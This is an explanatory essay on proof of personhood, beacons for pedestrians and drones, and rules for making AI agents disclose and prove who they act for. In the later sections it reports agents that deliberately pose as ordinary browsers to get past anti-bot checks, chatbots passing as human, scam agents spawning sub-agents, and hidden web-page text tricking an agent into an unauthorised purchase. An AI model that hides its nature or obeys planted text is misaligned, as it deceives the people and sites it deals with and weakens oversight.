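Buterin broadly supports proof of personhood, so his criticism is more useful than a blanket rejection. In 2023 he had few concerns about privacy. He thought iris codes might reveal a little, such as sex or ethnicity, but far less than street cameras already do, and he considered World's design much better than Proof of Humanity's public videos.

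He worried most about the hardware. Outsiders cannot be sure that an Orb has no backdoor, and if World allowed other companies to make Orbs, a single dishonest manufacturer could create unlimited fake identities. He expected that 3D-printed fakes would eventually fool even specialised scanners. Governments could ban Orbs, or force citizens to enrol with keys that the government holds. He reported that neither World nor Proof of Humanity saw many deepfake attacks at the time, because it was cheaper to pay real people to sign up.

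He also offered some answers. Inspectors could audit Orbs, much as they inspect nuclear sites. Each World ID could carry a private record of which Orb issued it, so that services could reject every ID from a compromised Orb. People could also enrol again and cancel their old ID, which would help anyone whose phone had been hacked. These measures limit the damage from a bad Orb, but someone has to notice the problem first and someone must have the authority to exclude the Orb, so users still depend on a central body.

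Buterin disagreed with those who would rather sabotage every identity system, arguing that one person could then always pretend to be ten thousand. Whoever could afford the most accounts would dominate online votes and discussions, and services would fall back on passports, fees or closed communities. He recommended combining methods by making tens of millions of people with biometric IDs the first members of a vouching network.

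### One identity per person

In his 2025 essay, Buterin accepted that zero-knowledge proofs prevent a great deal of needless disclosure. He argued that the remaining danger comes from limiting each person to one identity, and that it is the same whether that identity is tied to an iris or a passport.

His first example is people who keep a second account. An ordinary person today can open about five Google accounts, and use one under their own name and another to ask about an illness or criticise an employer. If each service allows only one account per person, they have to do everything there through that account. They could end up less anonymous than they are now, even though the service never learns their name from the credential.

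The rule also makes coercion easier. Tags are unlinkable only while the secret stays private, and a government or employer can demand it. Buterin points out that the United States already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Someone with an unknown number of casual accounts can hand over two and hide the rest. But if everyone is known to have exactly one account per service, or exactly five, an official can tell when the list is complete.

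Buterin's ideal is a system in which *N* identities cost *N*². If the first account costs $1, three accounts cost $9 in total, which many people could afford, while 10,000 cost $100 million. At a flat $1 each, 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000. The square comes from his model of voting, in which someone with ten times the resources has ten times the votes and gains ten times as much from each, so their votes together are worth a hundred times as much to them.

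However, the seller has to know how many accounts a buyer already has. Otherwise an attacker could pretend to be 10,000 new customers and pay $1 each time. A strict one-per-person credential could make counting possible, but Buterin wants to avoid one. He therefore settles for an approximation he calls pluralistic identity, in which many providers issue IDs and none dominates. Most people can get a few kinds of ID easily, and each further one takes more effort. If an injury prevents someone from using an iris scanner, they probably still have a passport.

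Adler and colleagues had proposed something close to this a year earlier. They also reject a single issuer in favor of several, each of which would give a person only one credential. A service could also allow more than one account per credential. To allow three, it would accept the tags *H*(*s*, service name, 1), *H*(*s*, service name, 2) and *H*(*s*, service name, 3), and would have no way to tell that they came from the same person. If a service accepts five issuers and allows two accounts per credential, each person can have ten accounts. Someone who wants a botnet of 10,000 then needs the credentials of 1,000 people. However, a person the service bans can come back nine times.

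That answers Buterin's worry about second accounts only if services are generous, and he expects them to do whatever suits their business. To address coercion, he mentions a design in which the user and the service compute the tag together, so the user can't reveal their account there without the service's help. He concedes that this makes coercion harder but doesn't prevent it, and a government that can threaten a user can often threaten the service too.

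A personhood credential has to be compared with whatever the service would otherwise use. Adler and colleagues fear that websites overwhelmed by bots will demand legal identity from everyone. A credential is much more private than a passport check, but it is worse than an email address for anyone who needs a second account. The case for credentials is strongest for services that already ask for ID, such as an AI company trying to enforce a ban, and weakest for an ordinary discussion forum that still works without ID checks.

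The plurality Buterin wants would also end if one provider came close to serving everyone, because services could then make it the only way to log in. World, with 18 million verified people, is far from that. According to IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, Human Passport (formerly Gitcoin Passport) already takes the plural approach by combining many weak signals into one score. But a service that accepts a single strong credential has less to check and fewer duplicates to handle, so competition could still favour the dominant provider Buterin wants to avoid.

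## The case that machines must protect people who send no signal

Someone who refuses to get a World ID can usually use another website, but a pedestrian without a beacon still has to cross the road. Cycling and walking groups therefore hold that whoever brings a danger into the street has to control it. A person on foot can hardly hurt anyone in a car, but the car can kill them, so the carmaker must ensure that the car can detect people without beacons before putting it on public streets.

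City officials in the United States take the same view. The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) has called safe operation without external sensors non-negotiable, according to Schmitt, in *Wear a Sensor Everywhere Just to Stay Alive?*

### The dispute over "beaconisation"

The argument became public in 2017, when the US broadcaster NPR interviewed Anthony Rowe, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. Rowe had loaded a bicycle with equipment to predict its movements and warn nearby cars. He said he wouldn't want to ride it every day, but hoped that a phone would eventually replace the equipment. Streetsblog USA, a news site that campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport, replied that such equipment made sense for testing but that no car on public streets should need it. It pointed out that one detection algorithm of the time found only 74 percent of cyclists.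 Either side could cite that figure, as evidence that cars need help detecting cyclists or that such cars shouldn't be on the road.

The European Cyclists' Federation, quoted in the same article, asked whether children walking to school would need devices too. It thought cities already knew how to protect cyclists, with lower speeds, fewer cars and separate cycle paths. Lower speeds compare well with beacons. In the earlier example of a child behind a van, a driver at 50 km/h needed an extra second's warning from a beacon to avoid hitting her. At 30 km/h, with the same reactions and brakes, the car stops in 10.5 metres without the extra warning, whether or not the child has a phone. However, everyone who drives down that street has a slower journey.

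In 2018 Manuel Marsilio of the Confederation of the European Bicycle Industry took the other side, telling a conference in Geneva that "bicycles will definitely have to communicate with other vehicles," according to The Register's *Slap visibility beacons on bikes so they can chat to auto autos*. He argued that human drivers struggle to see cyclists, and that automated cars find bicycles harder to detect than anything else. When a reporter pressed him, he said he could imagine a future in which cyclists had to have sensors. The Bicycle Association of Great Britain, another trade body, supported beacons. Schmitt suspected that Marsilio might see beacons as one more gadget to sell. Cycling UK, which represents riders, had told Parliament in 2017 that developers who make errors in driverless technology should face prosecution.

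In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A beacon might have helped the car identify her as a pedestrian, but better software could have done so without one.

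The dispute revived in November 2021, when Forbes reported that a passage in the US infrastructure bill endorsed "beaconization". ETA, a British company that insures cyclists, warned in *'Beaconisation' will heap further blame on cyclists and pedestrians* (2021) that people without beacons would be blamed when a car hit them. Driverless taxis have since carried passengers through cities full of cyclists who send no signal, so Marsilio's forecast hasn't come true so far. People could still be pressured to carry beacons that cars don't strictly need.

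### From optional to expected

That pressure doesn't require a law. It could build up gradually:

1. Beacons go on sale as an optional extra, and many people carry one because it makes them safer.
2. Carmakers notice that most pedestrians have beacons, and spend less on detecting the rest.
3. Insurers and courts come to regard a beacon as something a careful person carries.
4. A person without one is more likely to be hit and receives less compensation, so carrying a beacon is optional only in name.

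Carmakers could cut back on detection without making their average results any worse. Suppose a regulator allows a car to miss 5 percent of pedestrians in a difficult test. Without beacons, the car's sensors can miss no more than 5 percent. If 80 percent of pedestrians carry beacons that always work, the sensors can miss 25 percent of the others, and the car still misses only 5 percent overall. The risk to people without beacons has grown fivefold, and the average conceals it. In general, if the permitted share of misses is *m* and a share *c* of pedestrians carry beacons, the sensors can miss *m*/(1 − *c*) of the rest. (The figures are invented.)

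No carmaker is known to have done this. A regulator could prevent it by testing each car separately on people who send no signal and applying the same 5 percent limit to them.

There is better evidence that courts can turn an optional precaution into an expected one. In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), the English Court of Appeal reduced a driver's compensation because he hadn't worn a seat belt, although the law didn't require drivers to wear one until 1983. The court set standard reductions of 25 percent where a belt would have prevented the injuries and 15 percent where it would have made them considerably less severe.

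In *Smith v Finch* (2009), a High Court judge applied the same reasoning to a cyclist who wasn't wearing a helmet, though no law required one. The cyclist still received full compensation, because the motorcyclist who hit him couldn't prove that a helmet would have made a difference. It might be easier to prove that a beacon would have, because an engineer could use the car's records to calculate when a signal would have arrived and whether the car could then have stopped.

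ETA's main example doesn't support its belief that judges have already ruled against people for not wearing high-visibility clothing. A speeding driver hit Bethany Probert, a child, as she walked along a grass verge, and left her with permanent brain damage. By ETA's account, a judge awarded her £5 million. The driver's insurer argued that she was partly at fault because she hadn't worn high-visibility clothing. Her family felt they had little choice but to accept a lower settlement, presumably because they couldn't risk losing, so the insurer saved money with an argument that no court had accepted.

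A missing beacon would affect compensation more in some places than in others. In Maryland, Virginia and two other US states, an injured person who was even slightly at fault generally cannot recover any damages. In France, a 1985 law entitles pedestrians and cyclists to full compensation for injuries from a motor vehicle unless their own behaviour was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Legislators who want beacons to be voluntary, and don't want people blamed for going without one, could copy the French rule or forbid courts to treat a missing beacon as evidence of carelessness.

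### Who could prevent the collision most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That may not be the party who created the danger.

Suppose a town has 50,000 pedestrians, a beacon costs $20 and better sensors cost $500 a car. Beacons for everyone cost $1 million. If the town has 1,000 automated cars, better sensors cost $500,000, so the carmakers are the cheapest cost avoiders. If it has 10,000, the sensors cost $5 million, so the pedestrians are the cheapest cost avoiders. On these figures, the case for asking pedestrians to adapt gets stronger as the number of automated cars grows. It is stronger still if people already own phones that can transmit, because a beacon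 then costs almost nothing.

But the calculation assumes that the two remedies work equally well. People forget their beacons, visitors arrive without them, and each car also needs a receiver. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed refining the approach by placing the duty on whichever side can better compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and act on the answer. A carmaker has crash data, engineers and the ability to update thousands of cars at once, while a nine-year-old has none of these. For most pedestrians, this version favours placing the duty on the carmaker, though an adult who cycles at night can easily judge whether a lamp is worth buying.

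Cycling groups could reject both versions. Their principle concerns who created the danger, and it would hold even if beacons were the cheaper solution.

### A right of way that depends on a transmitter

The fullest test of these arguments comes from aviation. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule that would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Operators now need individual permission for most such flights. The rule would cover deliveries, crop surveys, and search and rescue, generally below 400 feet, with drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg).

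The proposal relies on Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out works out its position by satellite and broadcasts it about once a second, along with its altitude, speed and an identifying code. Aircraft with ADS-B In can receive these broadcasts. Since 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out in the busiest airspace, but not in much of the low-altitude airspace where balloons, gliders and crop-dusters fly.

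Under current rules, right of way depends mainly on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre, so an aeroplane gives way to a balloon. All pilots must also look out for one another, whatever equipment they carry. Part 108 would instead give drones presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions listed in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Drones would have to give way to:

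- an aircraft that broadcasts its position with ADS-B Out or another approved device
- any aircraft in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busy airports
- any aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- any aircraft over the most densely populated areas, known as Category 5

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which has 300,000 members, found a further complication. AOPA (2025) reads the FAA's explanation as giving drones priority within "shielded areas" close to structures, even over aircraft that broadcast. On that reading, the proposal works like this:

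| Where the crewed aircraft is | If it broadcasts | If it doesn't broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| **Class B or C airspace, or over a Category 5 area** | Drone gives way | Drone gives way, and must be able to detect it |
| **Taking off or landing at an airport elsewhere** | Drone gives way | Drone gives way, but needn't be able to detect it |
| **Other low-altitude airspace** | Drone gives way | Crewed aircraft gives way |
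| **Within 50 feet of certain structures** | Crewed aircraft gives way | Crewed aircraft gives way |

Under the second row, a drone at a small country airfield would have to give way to an aircraft it might be unable to detect. The operator could comply by keeping the drone away from the airfield, but many private airstrips don't appear on charts.

The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on every crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided that the cost and burden made this "not tenable", according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. The agency planned to approve a cheap portable device that pilots could use "solely to retain right-of-way" over drones. It also thought collisions were more likely in Class B and C airspace, where most low-flying aircraft near airports are, so it required drones there to detect aircraft that send no signal.

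An advisory committee had proposed a similar arrangement in 2022. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the committee wanted to improve safety by encouraging low-flying pilots to use transmitters. Wing (2022), a drone delivery company that served on the committee, said crewed aircraft would have to yield to drones if they "choose to remain unequipped."

This is close to the sequence that cycling groups fear, except that the FAA skipped the step of making the signal compulsory. It rejected that as too expensive, then proposed to take priority away from most pilots who don't send one.

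### What the pilots objected to

Pilots replied that they can't give way to something they can't see. AOPA cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study of aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The researchers estimated that a pilot had well under a 50 percent chance of spotting a small drone, and under 10 percent for the sizes many hobbyists fly. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. At 90 knots, an aeroplane covers about 580 metres in that time, so its pilot would have to spot even a hovering drone from at least that far away.

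An ADS-B receiver wouldn't help pilots detect drones, because the proposal prohibited drones from transmitting ADS-B Out. The FAA had introduced a similar ban for small drones in 2020 because it feared that large numbers of transmitters could make crewed flights less safe, as Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.53 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out prohibition* explains. Under the proposal, pilots would have to send a signal to keep priority over drones that were forbidden to send the same one. Pilot groups called the result a "one-way visibility gap", according to DLA Piper (2025).

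Going without a transmitter isn't always a choice, either. AOPA counts at least 17,000 American aircraft that can't carry ordinary ADS-B Out because they have no electrical system. The FAA's portable device would suit many of them, but no approved version was on sale. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), whose members include many builders and pilots of light aircraft, said a balloon might not be able to avoid a drone even with plenty of warning. In General Aviation News' *Proposed rules would give drones right of way under 400 feet AGL* (2025), the EAA said the FAA was asking pilots to help pay for a profitable drone industry "or risk life and limb". It wanted any portable device to be anonymous, since anyone with a receiver can follow an aircraft that broadcasts its identity.

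The FAA's assumption that few aircraft fly low also looks weak. The helicopter trade association VAI surveyed a small sample of its members, and its *Part 108* reports that they flew more than 40,000 hours a year within 400 feet of structures. More than 25,000 of those hours were within 50 feet, where drones would have priority over everyone.

AOPA wants pilots to carry portable transmitters and asks the government to subsidise them. But it says signals should be only one layer of protection, because transmitters fail and hills or buildings can block the signals at low altitude. In AOPA's *Manned Aviation Statement of Alignment Regarding Part 108* (2025), AOPA and nine other groups demanded that drones be able to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft in all airspace.

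A second layer of detection reduces the number of aircraft a drone misses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90 percent of low-flying aircraft have working transmitters. A drone that relies on those transmitters misses 10 aircraft in 100. If its own sensors also detect 80 percent of the silent ones, it misses 2. AOPA also pointed to two Amazon drones that had crashed into a crane in Arizona on 1 October 2025. The cause was still unknown, but a drone has to avoid cranes without a signal from an aircraft transponder.

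### Position sharing for everyone

The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), which represents companies that use aircraft, wanted a stronger requirement for signals than the FAA did. It urged the FAA to require electronic conspicuity on every aircraft, including drones, and to accept small portable devices as well as ADS-B (NBAA, 2025). Below 500 feet, drones would then give way to every other aircraft.

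NBAA's plan depends on signals as heavily as the FAA's, but it assigns responsibility differently. If a pilot's transmitter failed without warning, the pilot would unknowingly lose right of way in most low airspace under the FAA's proposal. Under NBAA's, the drone would still have to give way, so its operator would have a reason to fit sensors that detect aircraft that send no signal.

Heidi Williams of the NBAA called universal position sharing "the game changer for improving safety" (NBAA, 2026). She also complained that the FAA had asked about conspicuity devices without defining electronic conspicuity or setting a performance standard.

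Another proposal would separate drones from aircraft that send no signal. ASSURE's *A54 Final Report* (2021), a study of right-of-way rules, suggests airspace that can be reserved for aircraft without ADS-B. That would protect a balloon festival better than a crop-duster whose plans change with the weather. The EAA has long opposed segregated airspace and welcomed its absence from Part 108.

### Comments, a reopening and a deadline

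The FAA counted about 3,100 comments on its proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. (Trade publications have reported far higher totals, with Daleo giving more than 1 million in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* and Ambrose giving 1.9 million in *Rulemaking Watch*.) Many commenters supported wider use of transmitters, and some thought requiring them on low-flying aircraft was the only workable solution. A smaller group opposed new equipment for crewed aircraft and wanted drone operators to pay more of the cost.

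On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days. It said it wanted more views on right of way, but all seven of its questions were about devices. It asked which ones existed, how soon others could reach the market, whether they could be anonymous and whether they should warn the pilot when they failed. It did not ask whether a pilot without a device should lose priority.

Drone companies disagreed about whether their drones should have to detect aircraft that send no signal. Amazon Prime Air said every drone under Part 108 should be able to do this, partly because the ability also helps with birds and kites. It warned that equipment failure and human error would cause conspicuity systems to fail "even when properly installed", according to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*. Amazon reported that its drones had already detected and avoided crewed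 aircraft.

Wing opposed such a requirement even in busy airspace and over certain dense areas. It said the evidence didn't support one, and that the equipment would add weight, cost and complexity to small drones. Weight is a constraint for small drones, though the Amazon drones that hit the crane weighed more than 50 pounds each. But if a drone is too small to carry the sensors it needs, its operator can use detectors on the ground or fly it only where aircraft that send no signal are unlikely.

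*Beyond Line of Sight*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, sensibly proposes that drones be required to detect silent aircraft wherever they have a meaningful chance of meeting one, with transmitters promoted as an additional layer. It notes that population density indicates how many people a falling drone could hurt, but not how likely the drone is to hit an aircraft, since a crop-duster may fly over an almost empty field every day.

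On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent its final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress. Ambrose expected the final version to restore right of way to crewed aircraft, at least in low-altitude airspace they share with drones.

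### Ships' lights and bicycle lamps

Supporters of beacons can reply that compulsory signals are common and mostly uncontroversial. Ships must show lights from sunset to sunrise. Cars must have lights, and many countries require cyclists to use them after dark.

Some evidence also suggests that such signals work. In a trial in Odense, Denmark, Madsen, Andersen and Lahrmann gave 1,845 cyclists lights that stayed on day and night, and compared them with 2,000 cyclists without the lights. Over a year, the cyclists with the lights reported 19 percent fewer accidents in which they were injured. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own accidents, so the true effect may be smaller.

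Between the wars, Britain's Cyclists' Touring Club, now Cycling UK, opposed compulsory rear lamps for the same reason that some now object to beacons. It thought drivers should be responsible for not hitting whoever was in front of them. The lamps became compulsory anyway. As the club's argument implied, a cyclist who rides without one at night may now receive less compensation after a crash, yet few people consider the requirement unfair.

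Rear lamps show that a signal can go from optional to compulsory with an acceptable result. But a lamp has advantages over a beacon. Anyone with working eyes can see it, so it doesn't depend on which receiver a carmaker has installed. Its owner can check at a glance that it's on, and it doesn't broadcast an identifying number.

Laws requiring pedestrians to carry signals are rarer, though Estonia requires people on foot to wear a reflector or carry a light in the dark, and can fine them if they don't. A reflector costs very little, has no battery and works with any headlamp. If a beacon were as cheap and reliable, and every car could receive it, the objection to requiring one would be weaker. Requiring a beacon would still be harder to justify than requiring lamps on cars, because drivers choose to operate a dangerous machine and need a licence to do so, while pedestrians include children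 who are too young to manage a device and can't stay off the roads until they are older.

The rules at sea also separate the duty to look out from the duty to send a signal. Every vessel must keep a proper lookout, including for boats with no lights. A rowing boat needs only a torch or lantern ready to show in time to prevent a collision, and a ship under engine power must generally keep clear of a sailing boat. Outside busy airspace, Part 108 as proposed would have removed that kind of protection from most aircraft that send no signal.

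The sea rules suggest where a compulsory signal in the air would be fair. The owner of a powered aeroplane who refuses to fit a cheap, approved transmitter is much like a captain who sails without lights. A balloonist facing a delivery drone is closer to a pedestrian, because the balloonist can't steer out of its way and probably won't see it in time.

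## The case for identifying the AI agent instead

An AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks such as bookings with little supervision, can write an email or fill in an order form just as a person would. Websites that can't tell the two apart may ask every visitor to prove they are human. Supporters of agent disclosure argue that AI systems should have to identify themselves instead, so that people wouldn't need to prove they are human.

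The computer scientist Toby Walsh made an early version of this argument in *Turing's Red Flag* (2016). Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each steam-powered road vehicle with a red flag, to warn riders and horses. Walsh proposed a similar rule for autonomous systems, under which designers would make them hard to mistake for anything else and the systems would identify themselves at the start of any interaction.

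People often can't spot an AI by themselves. Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, participants chose it as the person 73 percent of the time.

### Three separate duties

Suppose an agent phones a landlord about a flat and then emails a photo of the would-be tenant. The landlord might want to know whether the caller is an AI, whether the photo is real and who would pay the rent, and each question corresponds to a different duty.

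A duty to say "I am an AI" helps the landlord decide how far to trust the caller. A duty to mark generated content helps anyone who sees the photo later, including people who never dealt with the agent. A duty to say who the agent acts for gives the landlord someone to hold to a promise. An agent could fulfil the first two duties without telling the landlord who wants the flat.

### The law in December 2026

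Europe has gone furthest in requiring AI disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI. Providers are the organisations that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. The rule also covers providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

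Providers can skip the notice if the AI's nature is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". But if an employee uses AI to help write replies to customers, the customers are dealing with the employee, so the duty to notify doesn't apply.

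The Act also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). People need software to read these marks. Anthropic says its marked text will look no different to a reader, though it plans to offer a detection tool (Axios, 2026, *Europe's AI Act gets real*). Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

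Visible labels partly address this. Organisations and professionals must label deepfakes, and they must label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity are exempt, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The third duty has the weakest legal basis. The European Commission says agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". But its guidelines aren't binding, and Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider could therefore contest the duty to disclose whom the agent is acting for until the EU's Court of Justice settles the question.

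In the United States, an older federal rule on automated phone calls comes closer to the third duty. Callers who use an artificial voice must state at the start who is responsible for the call, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Disclosure rules for chatbots come mainly from the states. California's bot law, in force since 2019, applies only when someone intends to deceive people about what the bot is, in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Newer laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, don't require proof of such intent.

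| Law | Who must comply | What they must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 50** | Providers; professional users for visible labels | Disclose the AI, mark its output, label deepfakes | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **California, bots (2019)** | Anyone who uses a bot deceptively for sales or votes | Disclose the bot | Up to $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law |
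| **California, companion chatbots (2026)** | Operators | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person could be misled; remind known minors every three hours | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| **California, AI content (2026)** | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Mark images, video and audio; offer a free detection tool | $5,000 per violation per day |
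| **New York, AI companions (2025)** | Operators | Give notice at the start and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| **Utah (2024, amended 2025)** | Businesses and licensed professionals | Tell consumers who clearly ask; in high-risk dealings, professionals must say so first | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| **Maine (2025)** | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | Disclose the AI if a reasonable consumer could be misled | Penalties under the state's unfair trade practices law |

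None of these state laws requires an agent to show whom it acts for.

### What a label does to the conversation

Firms can have a strong commercial reason not to disclose that an agent is an AI. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human or a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was one, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by almost 80 percent. Customers were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later in the call made the drop smaller, which gives firms a reason to delay, but the EU rule doesn't let them.

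The fall in sales doesn't show whether disclosure helped the customers. Some may have turned down a loan they needed, and others may have avoided one they would have regretted.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found a clearer loss in an experiment on cooperation with almost 700 people. Participants repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain in any one round by betraying the other. Each participant played with a human or a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bot was human. Participants who knew they were playing with a bot didn't overcome their bias even after many rounds with a cooperative partner.

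Both experiments used systems much simpler than today's chatbots, but the bias has persisted. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who received supportive messages written by AI. They rated a message as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written it.

A label seems to do less against persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although almost everyone who was told that an AI wrote the message believed the label. Disclosure may work mainly by letting people leave,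 since the customers in the sales study could hang up, whereas these participants had agreed to read the message.

### How an agent could prove what it is

A spoken notice is enough for a landlord, but a website needs identification that its software can check. Browsers and bots already identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a User-Agent string. Any program can copy another's string, so the string alone doesn't prove which program sent it.

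*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that could link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out what such an ID could contain. Each ID would belong to one instance of a system, roughly a single chat session, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. It would combine a unique string with information such as safety documentation, past incidents and links to the agent that created the instance.

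The ID has to withstand three attacks. Someone could alter it in transit, which ordinary web encryption protects against. Someone could forge one in a reputable company's name, which a digital signature protects against. Or someone could attach a genuine ID to a different agent, which the deployer can guard against by cryptographically tying the ID to the agent's output.

Chan and colleagues imagine a scammer whose agent creates many smaller agents to make phone calls. Each one gives its ID to the telephone company, which records it with the call. When victims complain, the police trace the smaller agents back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that police could probably trace the calls by internet address anyway, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also run the agents on their own computer without IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect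 any agent that lacked one.

Companies already use one part of this approach, request signing. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. The agent signs each request to a website, and the website checks the signature against the public key. An impostor who copies the operator's name can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

### Buying a pair of running shoes

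South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for an agent to prove whom it acts for. They adapt the technology behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Suppose Priya wants an agent to buy her running shoes for no more than £80. With request signing added, the purchase could go like this:

1. Priya logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token with information about her.
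2. She registers her agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own token, which can describe what it is and what it can't do.
3. She signs a third token, which allows the agent to buy one pair of running shoes for up to £80 by Friday. This delegation token refers to the other two, so a different agent can't use it.
4. The agent visits a shop and signs its requests. The shop checks the signatures and learns which company runs the agent.
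5. The agent chooses a £74 pair and presents the delegation token at the checkout.
6. The shop checks Priya's signature and confirms with the identity provider that the tokens are valid. It also checks the price, the type of item and the expiry date.
7. The shop charges the card that Priya has stored there, so the agent never handles her card number. It keeps a record of the authorisation in case of a dispute.

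The limit in step 3 helps even if the agent makes a mistake. Hidden text on a web page could trick the agent into ordering a £900 watch, but the shop would refuse the order because Priya authorised only shoes. The token would still let the agent buy a £79 pair that she finds ugly.

Shops have practical reasons to want these checks, because the law may not require even a basic notice. The European Commission excludes background exchanges between AI systems from the notice requirement when the exchanges aren't meant to reach a person. If the shop's own AI handles Priya's order and no employee sees it, her agent may have no duty to identify itself. However, the Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store agents' credentials, including proof of what they are permitted to do.

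### Why honest labels can make people look suspicious

Few agents had adopted any of this by the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined public information about 30 prominent agents:

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable User-Agent string and internet addresses, so sites can recognise them | 7 |
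| Present themselves as an ordinary Chrome-like browser | 6 |
| Sign their requests cryptographically | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

The index records what companies had documented, so some of the 21 may identify themselves without public documentation. Others avoid identification on purpose. Browser Use, for example, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet agent didn't identify itself, and sued in November 2025.

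The data-gathering programs behind chatbots can be just as hard to recognise. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced them by planting unique strings of text on websites and looking for those strings in chatbots' answers. Some of the text that reached Qwen and Reka had been collected by visitors that identified themselves only as Chrome. A site owner who blocked every publicly known AI crawler would have missed them.

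An agent's operator also has a reason not to label it, since a site may block any agent that identifies itself. Most websites block automated traffic, and World, the iris-scanning company, complains that an assistant trying to book a restaurant table "runs into the same wall" as malicious bots, according to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*.

One remedy is for sites to publish clearer rules. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file called agents.txt, in which a site sets separate terms for personal assistants, subscribers' agents and programs that collect training data. The paper's example file also includes an entry refusing malicious bots, but these are unlikely to identify themselves as malicious, so the site would need another way to recognise them.

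Labels on honest agents help a site sort its visitors, but they also make the unlabelled visitors more suspect. Suppose a shop's website gets 1,000 visits, of which 500 are from people, 400 from honest agents and 100 from harmful agents. If no agent carries a label, 10 percent of the unlabelled visits are harmful. If the honest agents identify themselves, the shop can let them in, but 100 of the remaining 600 visits are harmful, or about 17 percent. The shop then has more reason to challenge its human visitors, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

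Most sites can't require an agent ID from every visitor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a service that deals only with agents can demand IDs, but one that also deals with other visitors will find this harder. It can't turn away a person for lacking an agent's ID. If it wants to require some proof from every visitor, it has to give people a way to show that they aren't agents.

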